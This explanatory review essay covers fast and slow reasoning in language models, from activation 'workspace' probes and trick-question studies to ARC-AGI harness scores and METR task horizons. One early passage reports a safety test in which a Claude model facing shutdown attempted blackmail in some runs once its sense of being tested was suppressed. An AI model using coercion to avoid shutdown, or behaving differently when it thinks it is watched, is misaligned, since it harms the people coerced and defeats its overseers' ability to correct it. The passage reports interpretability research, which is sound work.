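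Suppressing the J-space hurt performance on grade-school math problems much less when the model wrote out a chain of thought than when it answered directly. The written steps apparently held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations. The J-space and the chain of thought both seem to serve as working memory, and a model that loses some of one can partly rely on the other.

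### Reading what the text leaves out

The J-lens can sometimes reveal an assessment that the model writes down only later or not at all. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space while the model was still reading the emails. In 71% of runs it later wrote that the situation was a test, and it never attempted blackmail. After the researchers removed the patterns for about 30 such words, it wrote this in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

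Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the study and published their replies in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, doubts what this experiment shows. Removing the pattern for "test" may only stop the model from writing the word, and that could explain the change in behavior, because what the model writes affects what it does next. Nanda expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behavior than for confirming them.

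An empty J-space would not prove that the model isn't thinking, either. The lens finds only ideas that correspond to single tokens, and a model may carry out a plan it has practiced often enough without using the J-space. The lens also lists ideas without showing how they relate. If "10 cents" appeared while a model was working on the bat-and-ball problem, we couldn't tell whether the model believed that was the price or was only supposing it. Evans and Stanovich treat that distinction as central to deliberate thought, so the study leaves a large part of their definition untested.

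### How much of a workspace it is

Dehaene and Naccache are two of the main developers of workspace theory, so they know it better than almost anyone but also have a stake in its success. They accept that the J-space resembles a human workspace in several ways. The model can report its contents, it is selective, many parts of the network can read from it and write to it, and the model uses it for flexible reasoning but not for routine work.

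Dehaene and Naccache were less sure about ignition when they read an early draft of Gurnee and colleagues' paper. Gurnee and colleagues responded by giving the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. Activations in early layers reflected the proportions fairly smoothly, but from about the layer where the J-space becomes readable, they settled close to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache count this as evidence for an all-or-none transition. They had also asked for proof that items compete for space. The evidence for that is weaker, because holding an idea in mind made the model only moderately worse at mental arithmetic.

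The capacity also looked too large to them, because people can keep track of about three or four items and the J-space has about 25 active patterns. But these patterns overlap a lot. After the model read "shark" in a list, its J-space also contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the list contained unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any point, and only one or two in a single layer. Even this smaller number doesn't limit a model as it would a person, because a model can use attention to look back at its activations for any earlier token and recover an idea that has left the J-space, whereas a person may have lost it.

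The biggest structural difference is that activity in the brain can flow back from later areas to earlier ones, which lets a person hold a thought for as long as necessary, while a transformer's forward pass runs in only one direction. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers may serve some of the same function, and that a model that keeps writing does have a loop, since each token becomes new input. Gurnee and colleagues likewise suggest treating the written text as part of the workspace. The text lets the model continue for any number of steps, but it passes along only one token at a time.

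Dehaene and Naccache also proposed borrowing tests from research on people. Gurnee and colleagues tried one in which the model read a passage that implied a country, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre for France, and was told to name either that country or a different one. Removing the implied country from the early part of the J-space barely affected the model's ability to name it. But when the model was supposed to name a different country, the removal made it about five times as likely to name the implied one. The J-space seems to help the model hold back an obvious answer, which people find hard to do when they are distracted.

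Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, want more evidence that the J-space is a single system. They agree that some of the model's representations are available for report and reasoning in a way that others aren't. But the available ones could be a mixed collection, some useful for arithmetic and others for writing stories, and each kind could reach the rest of the network by a separate route. A workspace would need shared machinery that controls what enters and passes it on.

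Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence of such machinery in a small set of attention components, about 1% of those in the relevant layers, that are especially good at copying J-space patterns from one token to another. With these components removed, the model could report an idea planted in its activations only 9% of the time, down from 54%. Removing the same number of other components had no such effect. Butlin and colleagues find this suggestive, but point out that each component might carry only some of the patterns. They add that the lens partly selects for patterns with wide influence, and that the study did not find the separate modules that a workspace is supposed to connect. The evidence does not settle whether the models have experiences.

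Nanda is less interested in the comparison with the brain, but he is convinced the model has a kind of working memory for intermediate results. With two students, he tested the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model that anyone can download. Swaps weakly changed what the model reported, and instructions to think about something had a moderate effect. Experiments with several languages also worked. But the tests of rhyming and arithmetic failed, and on two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate idea. Nanda thinks mistakes in the replication or the model's more limited abilities could explain the failures. For now, the strongest evidence that a model reasons through its J-space comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

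Nobody designed the J-space, which was already present in Claude after pre-training, before Anthropic trained the model to act as an assistant. Goyal and Bengio had suggested building a shared workspace into networks. These results support their idea that a workspace is useful, but not the claim that engineers have to add one. No one knows how training produced the J-space or what determines which ideas enter it. For example, asking Claude for the length of a line brings the number into the J-space, but researchers haven't found the part of the network that puts it there in response.

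## When slow thinking fails to correct a fast answer

Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude relies on its J-space to hold back an obvious answer when the instructions call for a different one. People also deliberate to stop themselves from accepting the first thing that comes to mind, and they need to notice when they have thought enough. The three views differ on whether a model's written reasoning does these things. If deliberation needs new structure, a network with no separate checker will often repeat its mistake at greater length. If deliberation is reflexive thought run for longer, written steps should help whenever each step is more reliable than jumping straight to the answer. And if thought doesn't divide into two systems, there is no general reason to expect slow answers to be better than fast ones.

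### How first answers improved

The early evidence comes from trick questions. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) tested human volunteers and ten OpenAI models on 150 new versions of three kinds of puzzle, including the bat-and-ball problem.

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
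| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (its most capable version) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| The same, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| ChatGPT-4, told not to explain | 88% | 10% | 2% |

The smallest models mostly gave answers that made no sense. Larger models handled the questions well enough to give the tempting wrong answer instead, and GPT-3 gave it more often than people did. When the researchers told GPT-3 to use algebra, it usually avoided that answer, but it made a different mistake more often than it solved the problem.

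The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their steps without being asked, but they succeeded mainly because their first answers had improved. Without the steps, ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right, and ChatGPT-3.5's score did not reliably change. Hagendorff and his coauthors produced a similar improvement in GPT-3 by giving it solved examples. On puzzles like the bat and the ball, 30 examples raised its score from 0% to 78%. The answer to each of these puzzles is the total price minus the price difference, divided by two, so a model can learn the pattern without learning why the tempting answer is wrong.

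This resembles the two-response experiments, in which most people who ended with the right answer had started with it. In both cases, we can learn little from a good final score about how well deliberation corrects mistakes.

The researchers also tried 50 questions with a false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses, rather than Noah, took on the Ark. GPT-3 detected the problem 18% of the time, or 54% when prompted to check for invalid assumptions. That is a large gain, but the prompt supplied the most useful part of the deliberation by suggesting that something might be wrong.

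### When the right answer is surprising

Current models rarely fall for the classic puzzles, so newer studies use problems the models are less likely to have been trained on. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 published findings about the effects of policies. Some findings were obvious, such as that expanding public health insurance increases the use of health care. Others were counterintuitive. For instance, when daycare centers began to fine late pickups, more parents came late, apparently because the fine turned an obligation into a service they could buy.

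Asking models for step-by-step reasoning helped with both obvious and counterintuitive findings, but much less with the counterintuitive ones. It multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 17.3 for obvious findings and by about 4.8 (17.3 × 0.278) for counterintuitive ones. A model that was right half the time would therefore improve to about 95% on obvious findings and about 83% on counterintuitive ones. When models had to say whether something rose, fell or stayed the same, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points for obvious findings and 13.8 for counterintuitive ones.

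Asking each question ten times and taking the most common answer didn't help much either, because the models tended to make the same mistake each time. Accuracy on the counterintuitive questions of this type rose from 69% to 71.9%.

The study is small for such a general conclusion. Only eight of the counterintuitive cases asked for a direction. The other 13 were yes-or-no questions, which the models nearly always got right. Three people independently judged which cases were surprising, and they agreed only moderately. Averaged over the five prompt styles, the models did about as well on counterintuitive directions (69%) as on obvious ones (68%), which is odd if intuition was the main source of error. GPT-5.2, the best of the four models, largely avoided this weakness and got 94.5% of the counterintuitive directions right.

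Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, found a different pattern in probability problems. They tested models from eight companies with reasoning on and off. The models averaged 96% on 50 textbook exercises and 59% on 20 counterintuitive problems, most of which required only elementary math. But reasoning helped more on the counterintuitive problems, partly because there was little room for improvement on the textbook exercises. The best model with reasoning, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, scored 84%.

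The two studies' results may differ because a model can correct an intuition about probability by doing a calculation, but has no similar way to work out how parents will respond to fines at a daycare center. Reasoning step by step about incentives may only give it more reasons to expect the fines to work. This fits Sotala's point that deliberation corrects errors when a person has learned a procedure for correcting them.

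Even when a model has a procedure available, it may apply the wrong one. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and sheep are behind the others. A contestant picks a door, the host opens another that he knows has a sheep, and the contestant can then switch. Switching wins the car two times out of three. In one variant that Avena and his coauthors used, the contestant wants a particular sheep, whose rich owner would pay to get it back. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens a door and reveals the ordinary one.

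The contestant should now stay. A contestant who first picked the valuable sheep (a chance of 1/3) was certain to see the ordinary one. A contestant who first picked the car (also 1/3) had only a 1/2 chance of seeing it, so the chance of both is 1/6. A contestant who picked the ordinary sheep can't have seen it behind another door. The chance that the first pick was the valuable sheep is therefore 1/3 ÷ (1/3 + 1/6), or 2/3. Several models still answered "switch", which is correct only in the original problem. Across the well-known paradoxes in the study, disguising the problem lowered scores by more than 20% on average, although some stronger models recognized the original anyway.

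Expectations can also override what a sentence plainly says. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, asked models about sentences such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail." Grammatically, the waiter delivered the mail. Without reasoning, models did about equally well on absurd and sensible sentences with one or two nested clauses, but with six they did about nine percentage points worse on the absurd ones. Reasoning improved accuracy, but in some chains of thought the models still replaced the absurd meaning with a sensible one, or refused to give an answer because it was absurd.

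### Reasoning from bad advice

A chain of thought starts from the prompt, which may contain errors. *Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) added short background notes to 6,828 multiple-choice school questions and tested two small models with thinking mode on and off. One question quoted a remark that nobody goes to a certain restaurant anymore because it is too crowded, and asked whether this was a paradox or an apostrophe. A misleading note defined a paradox as an exaggeration.

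| | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain from thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no background | 86.4% | 96.2% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3-8B, two misleading pieces | 74.9% | 77.0% | 2.2 points |
| Hunyuan-7B, no background | 70.1% | 83.1% | 13.0 points |
| Hunyuan-7B, two misleading pieces | 63.6% | 62.5% | −1.1 points |

Misleading information removed most of the benefit of thinking for Qwen3-8B. The model lost 19 points with thinking on and about 11 with it off, but it still scored slightly higher with thinking on. Zhao and his coauthors conclude from the larger drop that thinking makes the damage worse, though the result is less alarming than if thinking had lowered the score. The prompts also presented the false statements as ordinary background, so a model that relied on them was partly following the prompt.

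Avena and his coauthors instead added a user's mistaken opinion to their counterintuitive problems. Relative to each model's usual score, scores fell by 11% when the opinion was only a wrong number, by 7% when it included an invented argument, and by 34% when the argument was a wrong answer that another model had given. Having reasoning switched on did not clearly help.

When models reasoned more in the shopping study by Halimeh and colleagues, it was mainly the smaller ones that gave more weight to other people's choices, and mainly the companies' flagship models that favored preselected products less. Small models may therefore be a poor guide to how larger ones respond to bad advice, which limits what we can conclude from Qwen3-8B and Hunyuan-7B.

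### Thinking for too long

Reasoning models sometimes keep thinking long after they have the answer, which researchers call overthinking. Xingyu Chen and colleagues reported in December 2024 that one early reasoning model wrote 13 separate solutions when asked to add 2 and 3. In easy cases like this, the extra work mostly wastes time and money. Some researchers have found that overthinking also makes answers worse.

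In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about what people believe, including what one character thinks another believes about a third. On HiToM, the question set with the most deeply nested beliefs, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. Effort made almost no difference on two other sets. Limiting the small model Qwen3-8B to 1,500 tokens of thought raised its HiToM score from 48.1% to 70.6%.

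The researchers suggest that social reasoning needs a different approach from math, but a simpler explanation may be their limit on output length. Where they could, they capped a model's whole output at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. DeepSeek R1's mistakes on HiToM were concentrated at that length. Some models may therefore have run out of space before answering, and ending their thinking early would then help simply by making sure they gave an answer.

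Another of their results is harder to explain this way. Asking the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 to think step by step raised its HiToM score from 66.5% to 72.3%. Some deliberation evidently helps with nested beliefs, so fast answers aren't inherently better on this task.

The value of slow thinking also seems to depend on the subject. Yang, Gao and Wu (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, compared fast and slow answers from 15 models and found that slow thinking helped in math, physics and chemistry but could hurt in areas that depend more on knowledge. We would expect this if models usually recall the correct answer first in those areas, so that further thought mainly gives them chances to abandon it.

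In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive answer and an analytical one. They trained some copies of a model to prefer the intuitive answers and others to prefer the analytical ones. Both sets of answers averaged just over 80 tokens, so that the training would not simply reward length.

In one version of the small model Llama 3, the copy trained to answer analytically scored 89.9% on addition and subtraction word problems, and the copy trained to answer intuitively scored 80.8%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that draw on general knowledge, the analytical copy scored 60.9% and the intuitive copy 68.2%. The original model had scored 67.6% on StrategyQA, so almost all of that difference came from analytical training lowering the score. When the researchers trained more copies on mixtures of the two styles,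 the scores changed steadily with the proportions. The two styles therefore behaved more like ends of a scale than like separate systems, although gradual changes in the training mixture would tend to produce gradual changes in scores anyway.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The most widely discussed failure of slow thinking involves the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player can move only one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three less well-known ones, all of which could be made harder one step at a time.

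To move n disks in the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the target peg, then the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, which gives a minimum of 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023.

Shojaee and her coauthors compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and DeepSeek R1, with versions that did not reason. On the easiest puzzles, the versions that didn't reason did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the puzzle, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write less as the puzzles got harder, although they were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Putting the solution method in the prompt did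 not prevent the failure. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned to solve problems in a general way.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, appeared within days. One of its objections was that the models had to list every move, at about 10 tokens each, and a model that understands a method can still make a mistake when carrying it out thousands of times. The table shows how often a model would finish without an error if it got each move right 99% or 99.9% of the time.

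| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 0% | 2% |

A model with a constant 1% error rate would seem to collapse between five and nine disks, even though its ability hadn't changed. The token limit can't explain the failures. Lawsen calculated that 64,000 tokens were enough for 12 or 13 disks, and acknowledged that most models failed before nine. Lawsen's reply suggests that the models stopped before reaching the limit, and cites a replication in which one wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

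The objection about another puzzle, River Crossing, is decisive. Pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who can be left with whom. The researchers marked the models wrong for failing to solve versions with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, but those versions are impossible.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise result. The models therefore had the method available, but they could have written the program from memory, since it is a standard exercise in programming courses. The test doesn't show whether they could have worked out the method for an unfamiliar puzzle.

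*Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* (2025) gives a psychological explanation for the drop in effort. People's pupils widen as they try to remember more digits, up to about seven, and then narrow when the list gets too long. People seem to give up on tasks that aren't worth the effort, and the article proposes that reasoning models do something similar. The curves for pupil size and model effort look alike, but many processes could produce that shape. The article also suggests testing whether a "rest" restores a model's performance. This seems unlikely, because a network's parameters don't change as it writes, so it has nothing to recover from.

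In July 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues examined the objections separately by retesting models on both puzzles. On River Crossing, the models could solve versions with more than 100 pairs once the researchers left out the impossible ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at around eight disks, even when they could give the solution a few moves at a time, so the length of a single answer did not fully explain their failures.

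Akshit Sinha and colleagues found part of the explanation two months later by giving models the plan for a long task and testing only whether they could carry it out. The models became less accurate on each step as they went on, partly because earlier mistakes in the text made further ones more likely. The table assumes a constant error rate, so it overstates how well such models would do. Reasoning largely prevented this effect, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one reply.

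In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Each call gave the model the current position and the general strategy, and the model returned one move. The system repeated the call until one move was far enough ahead in a vote, then accepted that move. Supporters of both main views can cite this result, because the thinking consisted entirely of quick steps, but engineers had divided up the task and designed the voting that caught the mistakes.

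### Noticing mistakes

Meyerson's system didn't need a model that could find its own errors. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis tested that ability in *Illusions of reflection* (2025) by asking eight models to write new trick questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test. A valid question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy an existing question. When a question failed, the model had to explain what was wrong, write advice for itself and try again.

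The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. Valid questions from the first round still counted, so the share could not fall, and a second try alone would have raised it somewhat. In 97 of the 120 failures that the researchers classified, the model repeated the same kind of mistake after writing its advice. Reasoning models improved no more than the others. Three of the eight models also judged the questions, and one objection was enough to reject a question. Their verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, the repeated mistakes suggest that a model can describe a mistake correctly without using the description to avoid it.

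Psychologists use the term metacognition for monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. Weatherhead and colleagues' models were told which questions had failed, so they didn't have to do the monitoring themselves, but they still had trouble with control.

### Deciding how long to think

Some engineers use a separate component to check fast answers. *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, by Brodsky, describes one such system, SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), designed by Francesca Rossi and colleagues at IBM. A fast solver, such as a language model, always answers first. A controller then checks whether the answer is good enough, given what is at stake. If it isn't, the controller can send the fast solver feedback and ask for another attempt, or pass the problem to a slow solver, which often follows explicit rules. Rossi says one or two rounds of feedback are often enough.

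In published tests, Rossi and her colleagues had a simulated agent cross a grid while avoiding penalties. The system that combined fast and slow solvers made better decisions with fewer resources than either solver alone. It also relied more on the fast solver as it gained experience, much as practice turns planning into habit in the theory of Daw, Niv and Dayan.

In 2025, Vedant Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues described a version of SOFAI for language models that used a reasoning model as the slow solver. They tested it on debugging code and on coloring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a color. With feedback, the fast model often matched or beat the reasoning model working alone, in much less time. These tasks suit a controller because a program can check a coloring or run the code. Like Kambhampati's external verifiers, SOFAI is less useful when answers are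 hard to check.

Ziabari and colleagues tried a controller that doesn't need to check the answer. Their intuitive and analytical models both respond, and each response gets a score

R = w × H + (1 − w) × V

where H is the model's average uncertainty about its next token and V is how much that uncertainty varies, each as a share of the total for the two models. The weight w is below one half, so unsteady answers lose more than cautious ones. The system picks the lower score. Suppose w is 0.3, the intuitive model has an H of 0.4 and a V of 0.7, and the analytical model has 0.6 and 0.3. The scores are 0.61 and 0.39, so the system uses the analytical answer, although that model was less certain on average. The researchers report that this choice beat the individual models on nearly all their tests. But it saves no time, because the fast answer has to wait for the slow one, which was Evans and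 Stanovich's objection to theories in which both kinds of thought run in parallel.

OpenAI released GPT-5 to consumers in August 2025 with a controller, called a router, that sent each question to a faster or slower model. The router failed for part of the first day, and chief executive Sam Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable.

A model can also learn when to reason at length. In May 2025, Jiajie Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University used reinforcement learning to reward a small reasoning model for answering immediately, as long as its accuracy didn't drop. On three sets of math problems, its answers became 53% shorter on average and its accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points. It learned to use long chains of thought mostly on harder problems. The trained model needed no separate controller, which supports the idea that deciding when to deliberate can become a habit.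 But the training again relied on problems whose answers a program could check.

Boppana and colleagues used a model's activations to detect when its answer had settled, which let them stop it early. Anqi Zhang and colleagues had trained a simple classifier in 2025 to predict from the activations whether an intermediate answer was correct. Stopping the model when the classifier was confident enough cut token use by 24% without lowering accuracy. Such signals may be less useful for mistakes like the one about daycare fines, because when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its activations may show no sign of uncertainty.

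## Whether the gap bears on progress toward general AI

A model that stops thinking at the right point is cheaper to run and sometimes more accurate, but researchers disagree about whether better deliberation brings general AI closer. Some consider weak deliberation the main obstacle. Others think it was the main obstacle until recently and that longer thinking is removing it. A third group expects the main obstacles to be in other areas, such as learning from experience, the amount of data models need, or physical skill.

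Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, is the best single test of these answers and has a record going back to 2019.

### What the three versions ask of a solver

In version 1 of ARC-AGI, a solver works out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape and flip it. No task requires language or facts about the world. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds per task on average. Version 2, from March 2025, has the same format, but its tasks require combining several rules or applying them in sequence. People take about 300 seconds on these.

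Version 3, from March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. The player gets no instructions on what the keys do or how to win, and each level builds on what the player learned in earlier ones.

One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player has to discover how to move, then how fighting works, and then how the patrols behave. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played it in a setup that let it run its own code. Astra wrote a program to find paths through the maze, added one for combat and another for patrols, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. While playing, it had written small versions of the world model and planner that LeCun wanted engineers to give machines.

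The score for each completed level depends on how many actions the model used:

score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a typical successful human player needed and a is the number the model used. A model that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25%. The foundation stops a model at five times the human number, which would earn 4%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth only 1/15 of the total.

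The scale makes it hard to compare scores with people's. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, which means at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. An average person would score much lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates 48% for the average human tester on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, claims people reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI's estimate at least comes from logs of people's games.

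### Scores since 2019

| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | Winner of the first competition | About 20% |
| 1 | 2024 | Best competition entry, by the team MindsAI | 55.5% |
| 1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, with a very large computing budget | 87.5% |
| 1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| 2 | 2025 | Winner of the 2025 competition | 24% |
| 2 | Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
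| 2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| 3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

Competition entries had to run on a small budget, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of commercial models. The launch scores for version 3 also changed slightly. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25% for Opus 4.6 and 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The foundation's revised paper gives 0.5% for Opus and 0.4% for Gemini. A model could score 0.5% by completing only the first level of one five-level game, out of 13 games, as efficiently as a human.

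The history of version 1 supports the claim that weak deliberation was an obstacle. Language models grew enormously between 2019 and 2024, which gave them a larger store of reflexes, but they still did badly on version 1. Scores jumped when models learned to reason at length before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even the latest models of March 2026 did poorly on version 1 without that extra reasoning.

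The same record suggests longer thinking removed the obstacle, at least for puzzles of this kind. Version 2 was meant to require deeper reasoning than version 1, but the top score for a commercial model rose from 37.6% to 90.4% in well under a year.

People who want more structure can cite the competition results. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the top systems of 2025 worked in loops, proposing a solution, checking it and revising it. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a solver with no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the example grids, and it solved 13.3% of the public tasks in version 2 for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 competition, it reached 31.5% on the competition's own tasks. This gives some support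 to Chollet's idea of combining intuition with program search on a small budget, but it is only weak evidence that general AI needs such a design, because ordinary reasoning models score almost three times as high.

### One model, two scores

Astra's two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the program that sends a model the current grid, collects its next move and controls how much of its own earlier work the model can see.

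ARC Prize's Standard harness treats every company's model alike. The model can carry notes from one move to the next, but not its hidden reasoning. A person playing under the same conditions would forget their thoughts after each move and have to rely on their notes.

The Provider Adapter harness uses two memory features that OpenAI built for its own products. The model keeps its hidden reasoning from move to move, and when the record gets too long, the system condenses it instead of cutting off the oldest part. OpenAI had shown in July that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness of the time and 38.3% with both features on, while producing about a sixth as much text.

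ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The 62.7% score measures how well Astra learns a game when it has to judge in advance what it will need later and write it down. The model is fairly good at this practical form of Fodor's relevance problem, but not reliable. The 99.9% score measures how well it learns when it doesn't have to choose so carefully. Both scores come from the same network, so most of the remaining failures under the Standard harness were due to memory rather than a failure to understand the games.

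In the table, raising effort from low to high with the Standard harness added 37 points, but raising it from high to maximum added only 8. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes such levelling off as typical. Effort made almost no difference when the model's memory was kept intact. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with its reasoning switched off and its memory intact scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort without its memory intact.

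This fits Evans and Stanovich's definition of deliberate thought, which is based on working memory, better than it fits the idea that length makes thought deliberate. But the model still had a chance to deliberate when reasoning was set to "none", because it could write in its replies and every move gave it more forward passes. Under the Standard harness, it did better with no hidden reasoning than with a little. With hidden reasoning off, it may have put more of its thinking into notes, which the harness keeps, but ARC Prize doesn't say whether this is the reason.

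Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% are not directly comparable, though many people compared them, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. Astra's score is still legitimate. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses made for the test but accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as the settings and the cost are clear.

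### How far the gains carry over

High scores on ARC-AGI could mean that models reason well about new problems or that the problems are no longer new to them. ARC Prize suspects that familiarity partly explains the scores on versions 1 and 2. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt gave the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither the test nor any colors. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching the puzzles' color code. A developer can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, in which case the private tasks would resemble ones the model had practiced.

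The foundation made the private games in version 3 deliberately unlike the public ones. That helps, but every developer has known the format since the release. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports an independent check on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on version 3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, yet did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Training on similar games would produce this pattern, but this is one person's test and provides no evidence about Astra.

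*ARC-AGI-3* draws a broader conclusion from the earlier versions, that reasoning models succeed only where they know enough about the subject and training can check answers exactly, whereas human reasoning is not limited by knowledge of the subject. This overstates what people can do, since thinking longer does little for someone who hasn't learned a suitable procedure. The claim about models is more plausible, and if it is right, they should do worse on work that can't be checked automatically.

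Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, objects instead that such tests reward models for resembling people. His team measures how well a model can compress data into a rule and use the rule to make predictions. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he says that newer models did worse on this than older ones, and he suspects that developers are training for human-centered tests. The same article describes an amateur who solved a 60-year-old mathematics problem using ChatGPT, which supplied the main idea. If models got worse at Zenil's tasks while getting better at mathematics, his tasks may measure something that matters little for mathematics.

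### Longer tasks and open-ended research

Games take minutes, and a great deal of intellectual work takes weeks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how models cope with longer work. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then fits a curve for each model:

P(t) = 1 / [ 1 + (t / h)^k ]

P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which P(t) falls to 80%.

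METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in December 2025, were a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These figures imply that k is about 0.58. On the same curve, the model would complete about 71% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon (2 hours 42 minutes) but a slightly longer 80% horizon (32 minutes). So a model can have a longer 50% horizon than another and still be less reliable on short tasks.

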